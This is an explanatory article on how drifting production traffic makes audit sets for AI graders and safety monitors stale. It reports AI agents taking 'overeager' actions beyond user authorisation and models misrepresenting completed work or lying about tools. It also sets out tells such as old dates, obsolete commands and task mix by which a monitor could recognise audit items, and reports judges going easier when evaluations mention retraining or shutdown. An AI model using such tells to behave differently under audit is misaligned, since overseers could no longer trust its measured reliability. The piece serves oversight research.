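# How changes in production traffic expose outdated audit sets for AI graders and monitors

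## Why graders and monitors are audited, and how an audit set grows old

A grader is an AI model that scores or labels the output of another AI system. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM judge", because the model is usually a large language model. A monitor is an AI model that watches another system's activity and flags what looks harmful or forbidden. Both stand in for people, who are slow, expensive and prone to tire. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its requests for permission and over time stop looking closely at what they approve.

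Graders and monitors make mistakes, so their owners audit them by mixing items with known correct verdicts into the real work and counting how often they get those items right. These items are the audit set. The real inputs, with their prompts, responses and tool records, are the production traffic. Good audit items take a lot of labour to make, so owners have reason to build a set once and keep using it. Meanwhile, the users, tasks, tools and models behind the traffic change. This change is called temporal drift, and an audit set is stale when its age makes it differ from current traffic.

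### What a grader or monitor receives

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues at Megagon Labs write a single grading call as a formula in *MAWILE* (2026), their paper on a tool for auditing graders:

z = κ(M(P, R, x, y))

M is the grading model with its settings, P is the prompt that explains how to judge, and R is the rubric, which sets the criteria. x is the request that the evaluated system received, and y is its response. κ is the software that turns the grading model's raw reply into a verdict z, which may be a pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a choice between two responses. When the evaluated system is an agent, y is a transcript with tool records, which show the commands the agent ran and their results. The surrounding software may add metadata such as timestamps, model names or version numbers.

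P and R are normally the same for every input, so any difference between an audit item and a real one must be in x, y, the tool records or the metadata. A tell is a feature whose frequency differs between audit items and production traffic, which helps to distinguish the two.

Some graders see much less than this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a grader that reads only a model's reasoning, without the task that prompted it. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and it removes tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter there. An outdated error message in a tool output therefore cannot reveal to this monitor that an item comes from an audit, but an outdated command still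 could.

### How an audit works

An owner wants to know how often the grader passes bad work and how often it fails good work. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that measuring either rate requires gold labels, which are verdicts the owner already knows to be correct.

Some items have a known verdict by construction. If a grader receives two identical answers, the only right verdict is a tie, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tests for this. Other items get their verdict from a person or from later events. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) uses both kinds of item to audit a language model that looks for outdated statements in a software project's documentation. The answer key held 47 real outdated statements, which later edits had corrected, and 20 planted errors. An earlier check by a language model had already found 22 of the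 47, so the key is biased towards errors that such models can find. Many audit sets probably share this flaw.

Employers have long checked human workers by hiding audit items among their real work. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on Qure.ai's engineering blog, describes annotators who receive batches of 30 recordings, three of which have a known answer. The method depends on the annotators not knowing which three.

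Most recent research on judge audits tests whether a grader's verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library that Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built at the research organisation RAND, rewrites existing responses to test this. One kind of rewrite inverts the correct label, so a reliable grader should reverse its verdict. Others change only layout, wording or length, and the verdict should stay the same. The library can also edit an agent's transcript, message by message, until it violates or satisfies the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 15 of 16 transcripts edited to comply, but on only 11 of 16 edited to contain a violation. These samples are very small because the edited transcripts needed human correction. Reviewers had to correct at least one message in 14 of the 16 violating transcripts.

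MAWILE is a broader tool that varies the grader's prompt and rubric as well as the request and the response. It first repeats each unmodified item to measure how often the verdict changes by chance. A grader that is stable across these repeats can still be unstable when the items are modified. On pairs of answers to search queries, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict in at most 0.4% of plain repeats, but in 13.8% to 16.0% of cases after a change that preserved the meaning. Hassell and colleagues note that without gold labels, an audit cannot certify that a stable verdict is correct. The user must also supply the "representative evaluation items" that the tool starts from, and judge whether last year's items are still representative.

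Graders built on newer models still need to be audited. Across the twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language-model judge of 2026 changed an average of 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Monitors are audited in a similar way, but this is harder because real misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic tested its Claude Code monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The full monitor blocked 0.4% of the real calls, missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts and missed 17% of the overeager actions. The last set is small because an agent has to try something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it. With 52 items,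 a standard 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since made the monitor the default on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

Companies publish little about how such checks turn out. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found only two companies that had published information on monitoring their internal agents after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts get past later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees independently flag, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. By GovAI's account, neither company reports the age of the test material behind its figure.

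### Three ways in which an item ages

Suppose a company runs a monitor over its coding agents. In January 2026, the company froze an audit set of 2,000 items, some showing harmless work and some showing forbidden actions. Since then, one in every 1,000 inputs to the monitor has been an audit item, so the monitor goes through the whole set once every two million inputs. In December 2026, an engineer reviews the set and asks whether the monitor's scores on it still mean anything.

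The traffic may no longer resemble the audit items. By December, the company's users may ask for different work, the agents may call tools that did not exist in January, and a newer model may write the commands. This kind of ageing is easy to overlook because the 2,000 items themselves have not changed. How much real traffic changes in eleven months has to be measured.

Repeated exposure is a separate problem that can affect even items that still look current. If copies of audit items reach training data, the next monitor may learn the answers. This can happen, for instance, when the company trains that monitor on logged inputs and forgets to remove the audit items. Serving the same item twice does no harm by itself if the model has fixed weights and no stored memory, because it keeps nothing from one call to the next.

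The correct label for an item can also change. Suppose a January item shows an agent installing a software package and is labeled "harmless", but in June someone finds malicious code in that package. Or the company may tighten its rules, so that an action it tolerated in January is forbidden by December. In either case, a monitor that gives the right answer loses a point if the audit set still has the old label.

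*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) covers a related field, stored safety verdicts on tools that AI models can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Of 18,543 live verdicts, 747 (about 4%) referred to a description that the tool's publisher no longer displayed. In 368 of these cases the publisher had changed the description after the verdict, and in the other 379 the scanner had read a copy that was already out of date. Only 13 of the 747 verdicts had passed their expiry date, so retiring verdicts by expiry date would have missed nearly all of them.

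These were verdicts in daily use and not audit items, which include their text. But the 379 have a close counterpart in auditing. If the company in the example wrote its January items by hand or with a model, those items differed from January's real traffic from the first day. That difference is the construction gap, and an engineer who compares the set with December's traffic will see it mixed with the effects of age.

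Drift in the traffic is the main concern from here on. Exposure matters chiefly when an owner decides how often to replace items.

### Two harms, which can come apart

An audit set that no longer matches production traffic can do harm simply by measuring the wrong thing. Suppose that by December a third of the forbidden actions in the company's real traffic involve a cloud service launched in the summer, and no audit item mentions it. Each item on its own might still pass for December work, with nothing to mark it as a test to the monitor, but the score on the 2,000 items wouldn't measure how well the monitor catches forbidden actions involving the new service.

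Scores are likely to shift with the material being judged. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing only the style of a model's output could cause large jumps in the results of commonly used safety judges. Dev and colleagues tested layout-only changes on three benchmarks, and on two of them these changes produced the graders' lowest average scores. Anthropic's figures also suggest this, since the same monitor missed three times as large a share of the real overeager actions as of the synthetic attempts. The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap doesn't show that synthetic items are too easy, but it does show that results on one set can be a misleading guide to results on another.

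The other harm is that the grader or monitor may recognise the item as a test. Suppose an audit item shows an agent deleting branches on a shared server without permission, and one of the commands contains a date in January 2026. In December the item still measures the right thing, because deleting shared branches is just as dangerous, but the old date is a sign that the item is a test. If the monitor were stricter whenever it detected such signs, its audit score would overstate how well it performs in daily use.

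Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes between a model stating that the user means to evaluate it and merely stating that a question looks like a test question. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capability to tell tests from real use from the propensity to wonder about it unasked and act on the answer, and measures only the capability. Work summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) supports this second distinction, since recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

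Models can tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. Li and colleagues showed twelve models finished transcripts of assistants at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5.

This result does not show that graders can tell when they are being audited, even though graders also read transcripts. The models had to judge whether the assistant in a transcript was being tested, while a grader under audit would have to recognize that it is being tested itself. For a grader that scores benchmark runs all day, every transcript comes from a test, so recognizing a test doesn't help it predict which verdicts its owner will check. A monitor of production traffic is more likely to detect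 an audit, because a transcript that looks like a test is out of place there. Anthropic also measures the realism of "audits" on its Alignment Science Blog, but there the word refers to tests of coding agents, not of graders or monitors.

No published study seems to have examined whether a grader recognises audit items by their age. Most evidence on whether models recognise test items comes from assistants, so applying it to graders requires an extra inference.

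*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment on graders themselves. Three judge models scored the same 1,520 responses under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three described consequences of the scores, such as retraining or shutting down the evaluated model. On average across two safety benchmarks, the share of responses labelled unsafe was 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points lower when the prompt mentioned consequences. In the most extreme case, the share fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

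So a grader's verdicts can depend on what it has read about the purpose of an evaluation. However, Gupta and colleagues stated the stakes explicitly, and those stakes were for the model under evaluation. A monitor would face a harder task if it had to infer from an old date that someone was checking it, and it would have no stated consequences to react to.

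## How prompts, tasks and tools change in production

The traffic that reaches a grader or monitor can change gradually over months, suddenly overnight, or with the seasons. Gradual change gives the owner time to react, but a sudden change can make many audit items outdated in a day. Seasonal changes reverse, so an item that looks unusual in May may look ordinary again the following April.

### Gradual, sudden and seasonal change

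In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured gradual change in about 175,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the chat assistant in Microsoft's search engine. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6% and more complex research from 12.7% to 19.2%. By the end, users were sending about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation. A small language model assigned the task labels, so each share contains some error, but a constant error would not produce a trend.

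Traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, changed noticeably within three months. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compares samples of conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Traffic also became more varied, as the share of conversations involving the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%.

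A task can also surge and then fade. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan at first used ChatGPT mainly for writing and technical help. In Brazil, writing briefly exceeded 40% of conversations, then fell sharply. By 2025, people in the four countries mostly asked for practical guidance and information.

Sudden changes in traffic often come from whoever runs the service. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. The team suspended the GPT-4 service for budgetary reasons, and it had no traffic from July to October 2023. The share of toxic replies dropped sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update. A later release of WildChat has huge spikes in daily conversations, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced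 to large numbers of prompts with identical templates. Software seems to have sent these prompts automatically.

Seasonal change is easiest to see in data collected every day. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on 16 April.

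These patterns make an item's age in days a poor guide to how stale it is. An audit set sampled on 14 April would have far too many tax questions by mid-May. A single before-and-after comparison can also mix seasonal changes with longer-term trends. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, so some of that change will probably reverse. The choice of sampling window therefore matters when an owner rebuilds a set.

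### What drives the changes

Production traffic usually changes for several reasons at once. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic described eight months of change on Claude.ai that coincided with better models, new product features and a broader user base. The timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users from their first recorded conversation, which let them isolate the effect of new users. Individual habits changed little. The changes across the whole population were about three times as large, because people who joined later behaved differently from those who had joined earlier. Anthropic likewise reports that a rise in sign-ups around February 2026 brought more casual users to Claude.ai.

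Existing users may change more than this suggests. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants took a steadily wider range of topics to ChatGPT, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. But the number of different kinds of task per Copilot user fell by roughly 10% to 30%. The two studies cover different products and use different measures, so both results may be right. An owner can watch for new users more easily than for changes in existing ones. When a company extends its agents to another department, for example, it knows the date and can recheck the audit set.

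New applications can move a task from one product to another. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's API, the interface that other software uses to call the model. A grader applied only to Claude.ai traffic would receive fewer programming questions because programmers had moved to another product.

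A new application can also bring in different kinds of work. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions in May 2026 with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. About half the sessions involved business operations or text-based work, and only a small share involved software development. If a company has audited its monitor only on coding sessions and then gives its staff an agent like Cowork, the monitor will have to judge reports, checklists and presentations, and the company will have no audit results for that kind of work.

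The same task can produce a very different transcript in a new application. Anthropic's June report compares conversations that produce a blog post or article. The median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. A monitor that reads user messages and tool calls would therefore receive very different inputs for similar requests.

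Tools have also changed the traffic. Shinde, in *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year*, cites Anthropic as saying that early chat interfaces had no web search or tool calls, whereas its models can now work for hours on their own. Agents are also doing more work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

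World events change what people ask for. Some come on a known date, like the tax deadline, so an owner can plan for them. Others come without warning. If someone discovers a serious flaw in a popular software library, coding agents at many companies may spend the same week patching it, and no existing audit item will cover that work.

Privacy rules can change both the traffic and what an owner may copy from it. Zhao and colleagues published only conversations whose users had consented, and they removed names, phone numbers and other personal details. Suppose that in June a company starts masking customers' names before its monitor reads the inputs. Audit items from January still contain full names, so they now stand out. Conversely, if the monitor reads real names but the owner must mask them in any saved copy, even an item made yesterday will differ from live traffic, a construction gap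 that newer items won't remove.

### How far prompts drift in a year

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured drift over about a year with a method they call LENS. They started with 479,000 English-language WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and kept only the first prompt and response of each. They then sorted the prompts by time and divided them into 12 buckets with the same number of prompts in each. They call the buckets "months", although a bucket covers more days when traffic was lower.

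The study has 64 time-shifted settings, each comparing 1,000 prompts from one month with 1,000 from a pool of earlier months. The main measure is MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1, where 1 means two collections of text are alike. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues designed it to compare machine-written text with human text (*MAUVE*, 2021).

To compute MAUVE, a language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts lie close together. Software divides this space into regions and counts what share of each collection falls into each region. Call the old prompts' shares P and the new prompts' shares Q. The software then mixes them in varying proportions:

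R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

For each mixture R_λ, MAUVE calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P and of Q from R_λ, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. After rescaling, the two divergences for each λ give one point on a curve, and MAUVE is the area under that curve. The area is 1 if P and Q are identical and close to 0 if the old and new prompts share no region.

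The time-shifted pairs scored 0.54 on average, while pairs drawn at random from the whole period scored 0.96. Random pairs fall short of 1 because two samples of 1,000 prompts never match exactly. Similarity tended to fall as the time gap grew. BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences, averaged 0.24 for the time-shifted pairs and 0.57 for the random ones. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, differed little between the two groups.

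So a year is long enough for prompts to drift measurably. But MAUVE compares whole collections, so its score doesn't show how easily a monitor would spot a single old prompt. Nor does a score of 0.54 mean that 54% of the prompts are alike. Some of the drift may be peculiar to WildChat. The buckets mix its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 services, and the GPT-4 service had no traffic for four of the roughly thirteen months. If people used GPT-4 for different things, that gap alone would have lowered the score.

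Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Each pair contained a typical early prompt and an untypical later one. The later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format. One early prompt asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one set out detailed rules for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, reports a distinct cluster of Midjourney requests in WildChat, so this example may reflect one popular template rather than a general change in how people write. Choosing untypical later prompts also favours extremes. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the average sentence in English WildChat messages became slightly shorter over time.

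### Does drift in prompts affect results?

Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether models trained on older prompts do worse on newer ones. They trained copies of three small open models on 10,000 older prompts and their responses, and other copies on 10,000 examples from all months through the test month. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts in each setting.

The copies with older training data lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied 16% (the published rates sum to 97%). Without ties, they lost about 54%, which is only slightly worse than a coin toss. The paper's headline loss rate of 73% is much higher because it also covers shifts between user groups and between places. Models tested on a different user group from the one they were trained on lost 87% of comparisons, and models tested on a different place lost 88%.

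Time may have had such a small effect partly because of the study's design. The rival's training data also went back to the first month, so in the last test month only about a twelfth of it was current. In the tests on user groups and places, by contrast, all the rival's data came from the group or place under test. A rival trained only on current prompts might have won more often.

MAUVE was also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, making them more alike than the time-shifted prompts, yet the loss rate was about twice as high. An owner who finds a low MAUVE score knows that the traffic has changed but still has to measure whether the change affects the grader's accuracy. The loss rates apply to audits only by analogy, since a grader doesn't normally train on its audit set.

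### Old chats as a substitute for current traffic

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, a method called prefix resampling. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's current production traffic, which they estimated from about 200,000 or more conversations per model.

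The WildChat chats were two to three years old, but they predicted the production rates to within a factor of about three on average. If WildChat gave a failure rate of 0.1%, for example, a typical production rate might be 0.03% or 0.3%. That is precise enough to tell rare failures from common ones, because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. WildChat's errors were only 1.86 times as large as those from recent production chats, which were also imperfect predictors.

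The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work:

- misrepresenting whether work is complete
- promising to do tasks in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search as a calculator
- concealing uncertainty

Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This figure and the threefold average can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors, because six errors that large would pull the average far above three. A few extreme misses may account for much of the 37. WildChat did well on at least one result in this group, reproducing GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate.

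The type of task explains the difference between the categories better than age alone, because every prediction came from the same old chats. Failures in agentic work often depend on tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Age still contributes to the difference, because agentic work has grown so much since Zhao and colleagues collected the chats.

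This suggests that audit items showing ordinary chat may stay valid for years, while items showing agents need replacing sooner. The gap may be wider for a company that monitors coding agents, because the production rates in this test came from ChatGPT, which handles far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding agent Codex. These inferences assume that a grader's error rates, which the test didn't measure, follow the same pattern as an assistant's failure rates.

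A good prediction also doesn't mean that the old chats look like current ones. Current models wrote the final replies, so the test didn't cover cases where those replies were old too.

### Task mix and tool formats as tells

Suppose that when a company built its audit set, short chats made up 60% of both the set and the traffic. They have since fallen to 20% of the traffic but remain 60% of the set. Short chats are now three times as common in the audit set as in production, and long chats are half as common (40% against 80%). No single item looks wrong, because real short chats still arrive all the time, so the owner can find the mismatch only by comparing each type's share of the set with its share of the traffic.

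A change in tasks can make production traffic differ from the audit set even if nobody starts writing differently. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about tutoring averaged 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation and 1.08 for image creation. If tutoring makes up more of the traffic and image creation less, the average conversation gets longer.

Task mix is only weak evidence of whether any one input is an audit item. If one input in 1,000 is an audit item, as in the earlier example of the company's monitor, a random input has a 0.1% chance of being one. For a short chat, the chance rises to only about 0.3%. Five independent features, each three times as common in the audit set as in production, would together raise it to about 20%. But real features usually aren't independent. Short chats tend to have fewer tool calls, for instance, so counting both features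 would partly count the same evidence twice.

An outdated tool format can reveal that a single input is an audit item. Suppose the company's agents used to read files with a command called "open_file", and in June engineers replaced it with one that has a different name and records its results differently. If one input in 1,000 is an audit item, and the old command still appears in half the audit items but only one in 10,000 real inputs, then an input with that command has about an 83% chance of being an audit item.

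These percentages depend on knowing how common each feature is in the audit set and in current traffic, both of which the owner can count. A monitor that keeps nothing between calls can't work out for itself that short chats have become rare. It could treat the task mix as a sign that it is being audited only if its training or instructions gave it some idea of current traffic. An obsolete command would be easier to notice if the monitor's instructions listed the tools that agents now use.

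### Reweighting an old set

An owner can correct the effect of an outdated task mix on the average score without making any new items. This is called reweighting. Let q be a task type's share of the audit set and p its share of current traffic. Each item of that type then gets the weight

w = p / q

In the example, short chats get a weight of 20/60, or one third, and long chats get 80/40, or 2. If the grader is right on 95% of the short chats and 70% of the long ones, its unweighted score is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. Its weighted score, which uses the current shares, is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, so the old mix overstated the grader's accuracy by ten points.

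Real changes in traffic can require much smaller corrections. An audit set that matched Claude.ai's traffic in November 2025 would need a weight of 12/19, or about 0.63, for coursework and 42/35, or 1.2, for personal conversations to match the February 2026 figures. The remaining 46% of conversations would keep a weight of 1.

Reweighting makes the score less precise, because a few heavily weighted items count for more. By a standard approximation, the reweighted set of 2,000 chats (1,200 short and 800 long) is about as precise as 1,200 equally weighted ones. The more the new mix differs from the old one, the more precision is lost.

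The right shares also depend on which error rate the owner wants to measure. To estimate how often a monitor misses forbidden actions, the owner needs to know how those actions are distributed across task types, which may be quite different from how all traffic is distributed. If most forbidden actions happen in long agent sessions, weights based on all traffic will count short chats too heavily. Companies rarely know the distribution of forbidden actions well, because they find few real cases.

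An audit set with the correct share of each task type can still be outdated if the work within a type has changed. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. If higher-value tasks are harder to judge, a debugging item from October may be too easy to represent debugging work in April, however much weight it is given.

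Weighting the scores also does not make the audit items harder to recognise. The owner can only remove the mismatch in task mix by changing how often the monitor receives each type, for example by serving each short chat one sixth as often as each long one. Even then, an item with an obsolete command would stand out whenever it appeared.

Reweighting can't make up for a task type missing from the audit set, because there are no verdicts to weight. Anthropic's February sample contained few tasks that hadn't appeared in its earlier samples, which suggests that reweighting could correct for much of the change in chat traffic. But the index classifies tasks by the kind of work people do, so it doesn't count an old task with a new tool as new, even though the tool may be what matters for a monitor.

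At the company in the earlier example, a third of forbidden actions involve a new cloud service that no audit item covers. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the other forbidden actions. Its overall catch rate could then be from 60%, if it misses every action involving the new service, to about 93%, if it catches them all. The company can narrow that range only by testing the monitor on items that involve the service.

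## Dates, version numbers and references to events

An old date is easier for a monitor to detect than an obsolete command. If the monitor's instructions give the date as 10 December 2026 and the agent in a transcript creates a folder called "backup-2026-01-15", the monitor can compare the two dates. An old date alone is weak evidence that the transcript is an audit item, because real users also work with old files, but an audit item often contains several signs of its age.

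### Traces of time in an item

The most common traces are:

- explicit dates, as in "the report is due on 20 January"
- timestamps in logs, file names and metadata
- version numbers of software that the agent installs or runs
- names of products and AI models
- prices, such as the monthly cost of a subscription
- office-holders, such as a president or a company's chief executive
- recent events, which people often mention without a date ("since last night's outage")

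A timestamp usually gives an item's exact date, but most other traces only limit the range of possible dates. An item that mentions Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, can't be older than that, but it could be much newer because people keep using old models. Words such as "latest" and "current" help set the latest likely date, because few users would call a library version the latest release after a newer one comes out, even if they still run it.

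A date, version number or reference to an event matters only if the grader receives it. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, for example, would never receive a timestamp that appears in a tool output.

### The item's date, the training cutoff and the stated date

Whether a trace looks old depends on three dates. The trace's date is the day its content appears to take place. The training cutoff is the date after which the grader's training data contains little or nothing. The stated date is the current date given in the grader's instructions or by the software that serves it.

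These can fall in six different orders:

| Order, earliest first | Example | What could stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Item, cutoff, stated date | Item from January 2026, cutoff in June 2026, stated date in December 2026 | Everything in the item is familiar, but it is eleven months old |
| Cutoff, item, stated date | Cutoff in April 2026, item from September 2026, stated date in December 2026 | The item contains unfamiliar names and is three months old |
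| Cutoff, stated date, item | Cutoff in October 2024, stated date in September 2025, item set in August 2026 | The item takes place in the future |
| Item, stated date, cutoff | Item from November 2025, stated date in January 2026, cutoff in June 2026 | The item looks recent, but the grader's training covers events after "today" |
| Stated date, item, cutoff | Stated date in January 2026, item from March 2026, cutoff in June 2026 | The item takes place in the future, yet its events are familiar |
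| Stated date, cutoff, item | Stated date in January 2026, cutoff in June 2026, item from December 2026 | The item takes place in the future and contains unfamiliar names |

In live traffic, an item's date normally matches the stated date, and both fall after the model's training cutoff. Real inputs therefore contain unfamiliar names too, and an old item stands out because its date is far from the stated date. The stated date can fall before the cutoff if an owner holds it constant to get repeatable results and later moves the grader to a newer model.

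The gap between a model's training cutoff and its daily use is often several months. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) lists the developers' stated cutoffs for nine recent models. Six are in April 2026 or earlier, and three are in June 2026. A monitor built on any of these models would have little or no training data about the traffic it received in December.

A cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares each developer's published cutoff with the model's own answer and with the boundaries that the benchmark detected. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's published cutoff was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the detected boundaries were February 2023 and December 2024. An owner who asks a grader for its cutoff may therefore get an answer that is off by many months.

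### An item set in the future

In September 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported on a simulation set in August 2026, later than the real date that OpenAI's software gave the model. The reasoning of gpt-5-mini described a conflict between the user's date of 10 August 2026 and the system date of 17 September 2025, and included the option of asking whether to simulate from the later date. It also began to include doubts about other parts of the setting. One trace described the simulation as seemingly simplified because suppliers would accept bank details by email and deliver the goods.

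Andon Labs could not turn off the real date. In August, Willison (2025) had already shown in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that GPT-5 returned the correct date through OpenAI's API even when he supplied his own system prompt. In a thread titled *TO OPENAI*, a developer on OpenAI's forum posted what appeared to be the hidden system prompt, which contained both a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and the current date.

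A reader asked Andon Labs why it didn't automatically replace the dates in its simulation with today's date. The company had considered this but decided against it because its results would no longer be reproducible when it tested later models. Another reader pointed out that newer models would know about events after any fixed date, and Andon Labs replied that it sets the date in the future. August 2026 has since passed, so a simulation set then would now look old. An OpenAI employee said that the API team mostly favoured letting developers override the date, but that it wasn't a priority.

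Andon Labs published selected traces but didn't report how often the conflict arose or measure whether it changed what the model did. The developer who started another forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, found that conflicting dates confused some models and not others, which made it impossible to tell how the models would do on the real task in production.

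All of these models were doing tasks rather than grading them. But if a grader does react to impossible dates, future dates are the most dangerous, because a real log can be eleven months old but can't come from next August. An owner who postdates audit items to make them last longer would therefore make them easier to recognize as tests than if they were simply old.

### A true date that looks false

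A model can also reject a correct date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could search online, it accepted the date and apologised.

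Internet access didn't always stop models from treating recent information as fake. In February 2026, a user collected examples of Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning about search results. Gemini described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real models, as speculative, and it took genuine news pages for satire or an alternate reality. In one case it treated the correct date in its prompt as a further sign that someone was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so doubts in a model's reasoning don't necessarily change its final answer.

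Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* traces this behaviour, which the team calls date confusion, to a stage of training. The team wrote 800 prompts asking Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model checked how often Gemini's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

The team suspected that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses to prompts, caused the date confusion. To test this, it trained the same base model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the same 10,000 prompts with responses from different sources. The confusion persisted with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with responses from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Runs with responses from two more models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, fit the same pattern. Since the base model and the prompts stayed the same, the responses must explain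 most of the difference.

A small part of the data was enough to cause date confusion. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, about 7%, either the Gemini response or the Olmo response mentioned a date. The trained model showed date confusion when the team used Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for all the others, but not when it did the reverse.

Yet removing the 734 prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini responses apparently pass on the trait too, unless the training data also includes examples of a model handling dates normally. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that the prompts about dates are the strongest source of date confusion, but that the trait is consistent with the rest of Gemini's responses, so it returns when those prompts are removed. A developer who wants a grader without this trait would probably do better to replace the bad examples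 than to delete them.

Google's models may not be the only ones that doubt dates. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reported a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models didn't doubt dates much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. Summarising a recent document is also fairly similar to grading, although the models in the experiments didn't have to give verdicts.

### Which set looks out of place

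A date can distinguish audit items from current traffic by making either one look out of place. Suppose the company in the running example is choosing between two monitors, both with a cutoff in June 2026. Monitor A accepts the stated date of December 2026, so January's audit items look eleven months old. Monitor B treats any date after its cutoff as doubtful, so the January items look normal and the real December traffic looks made up.

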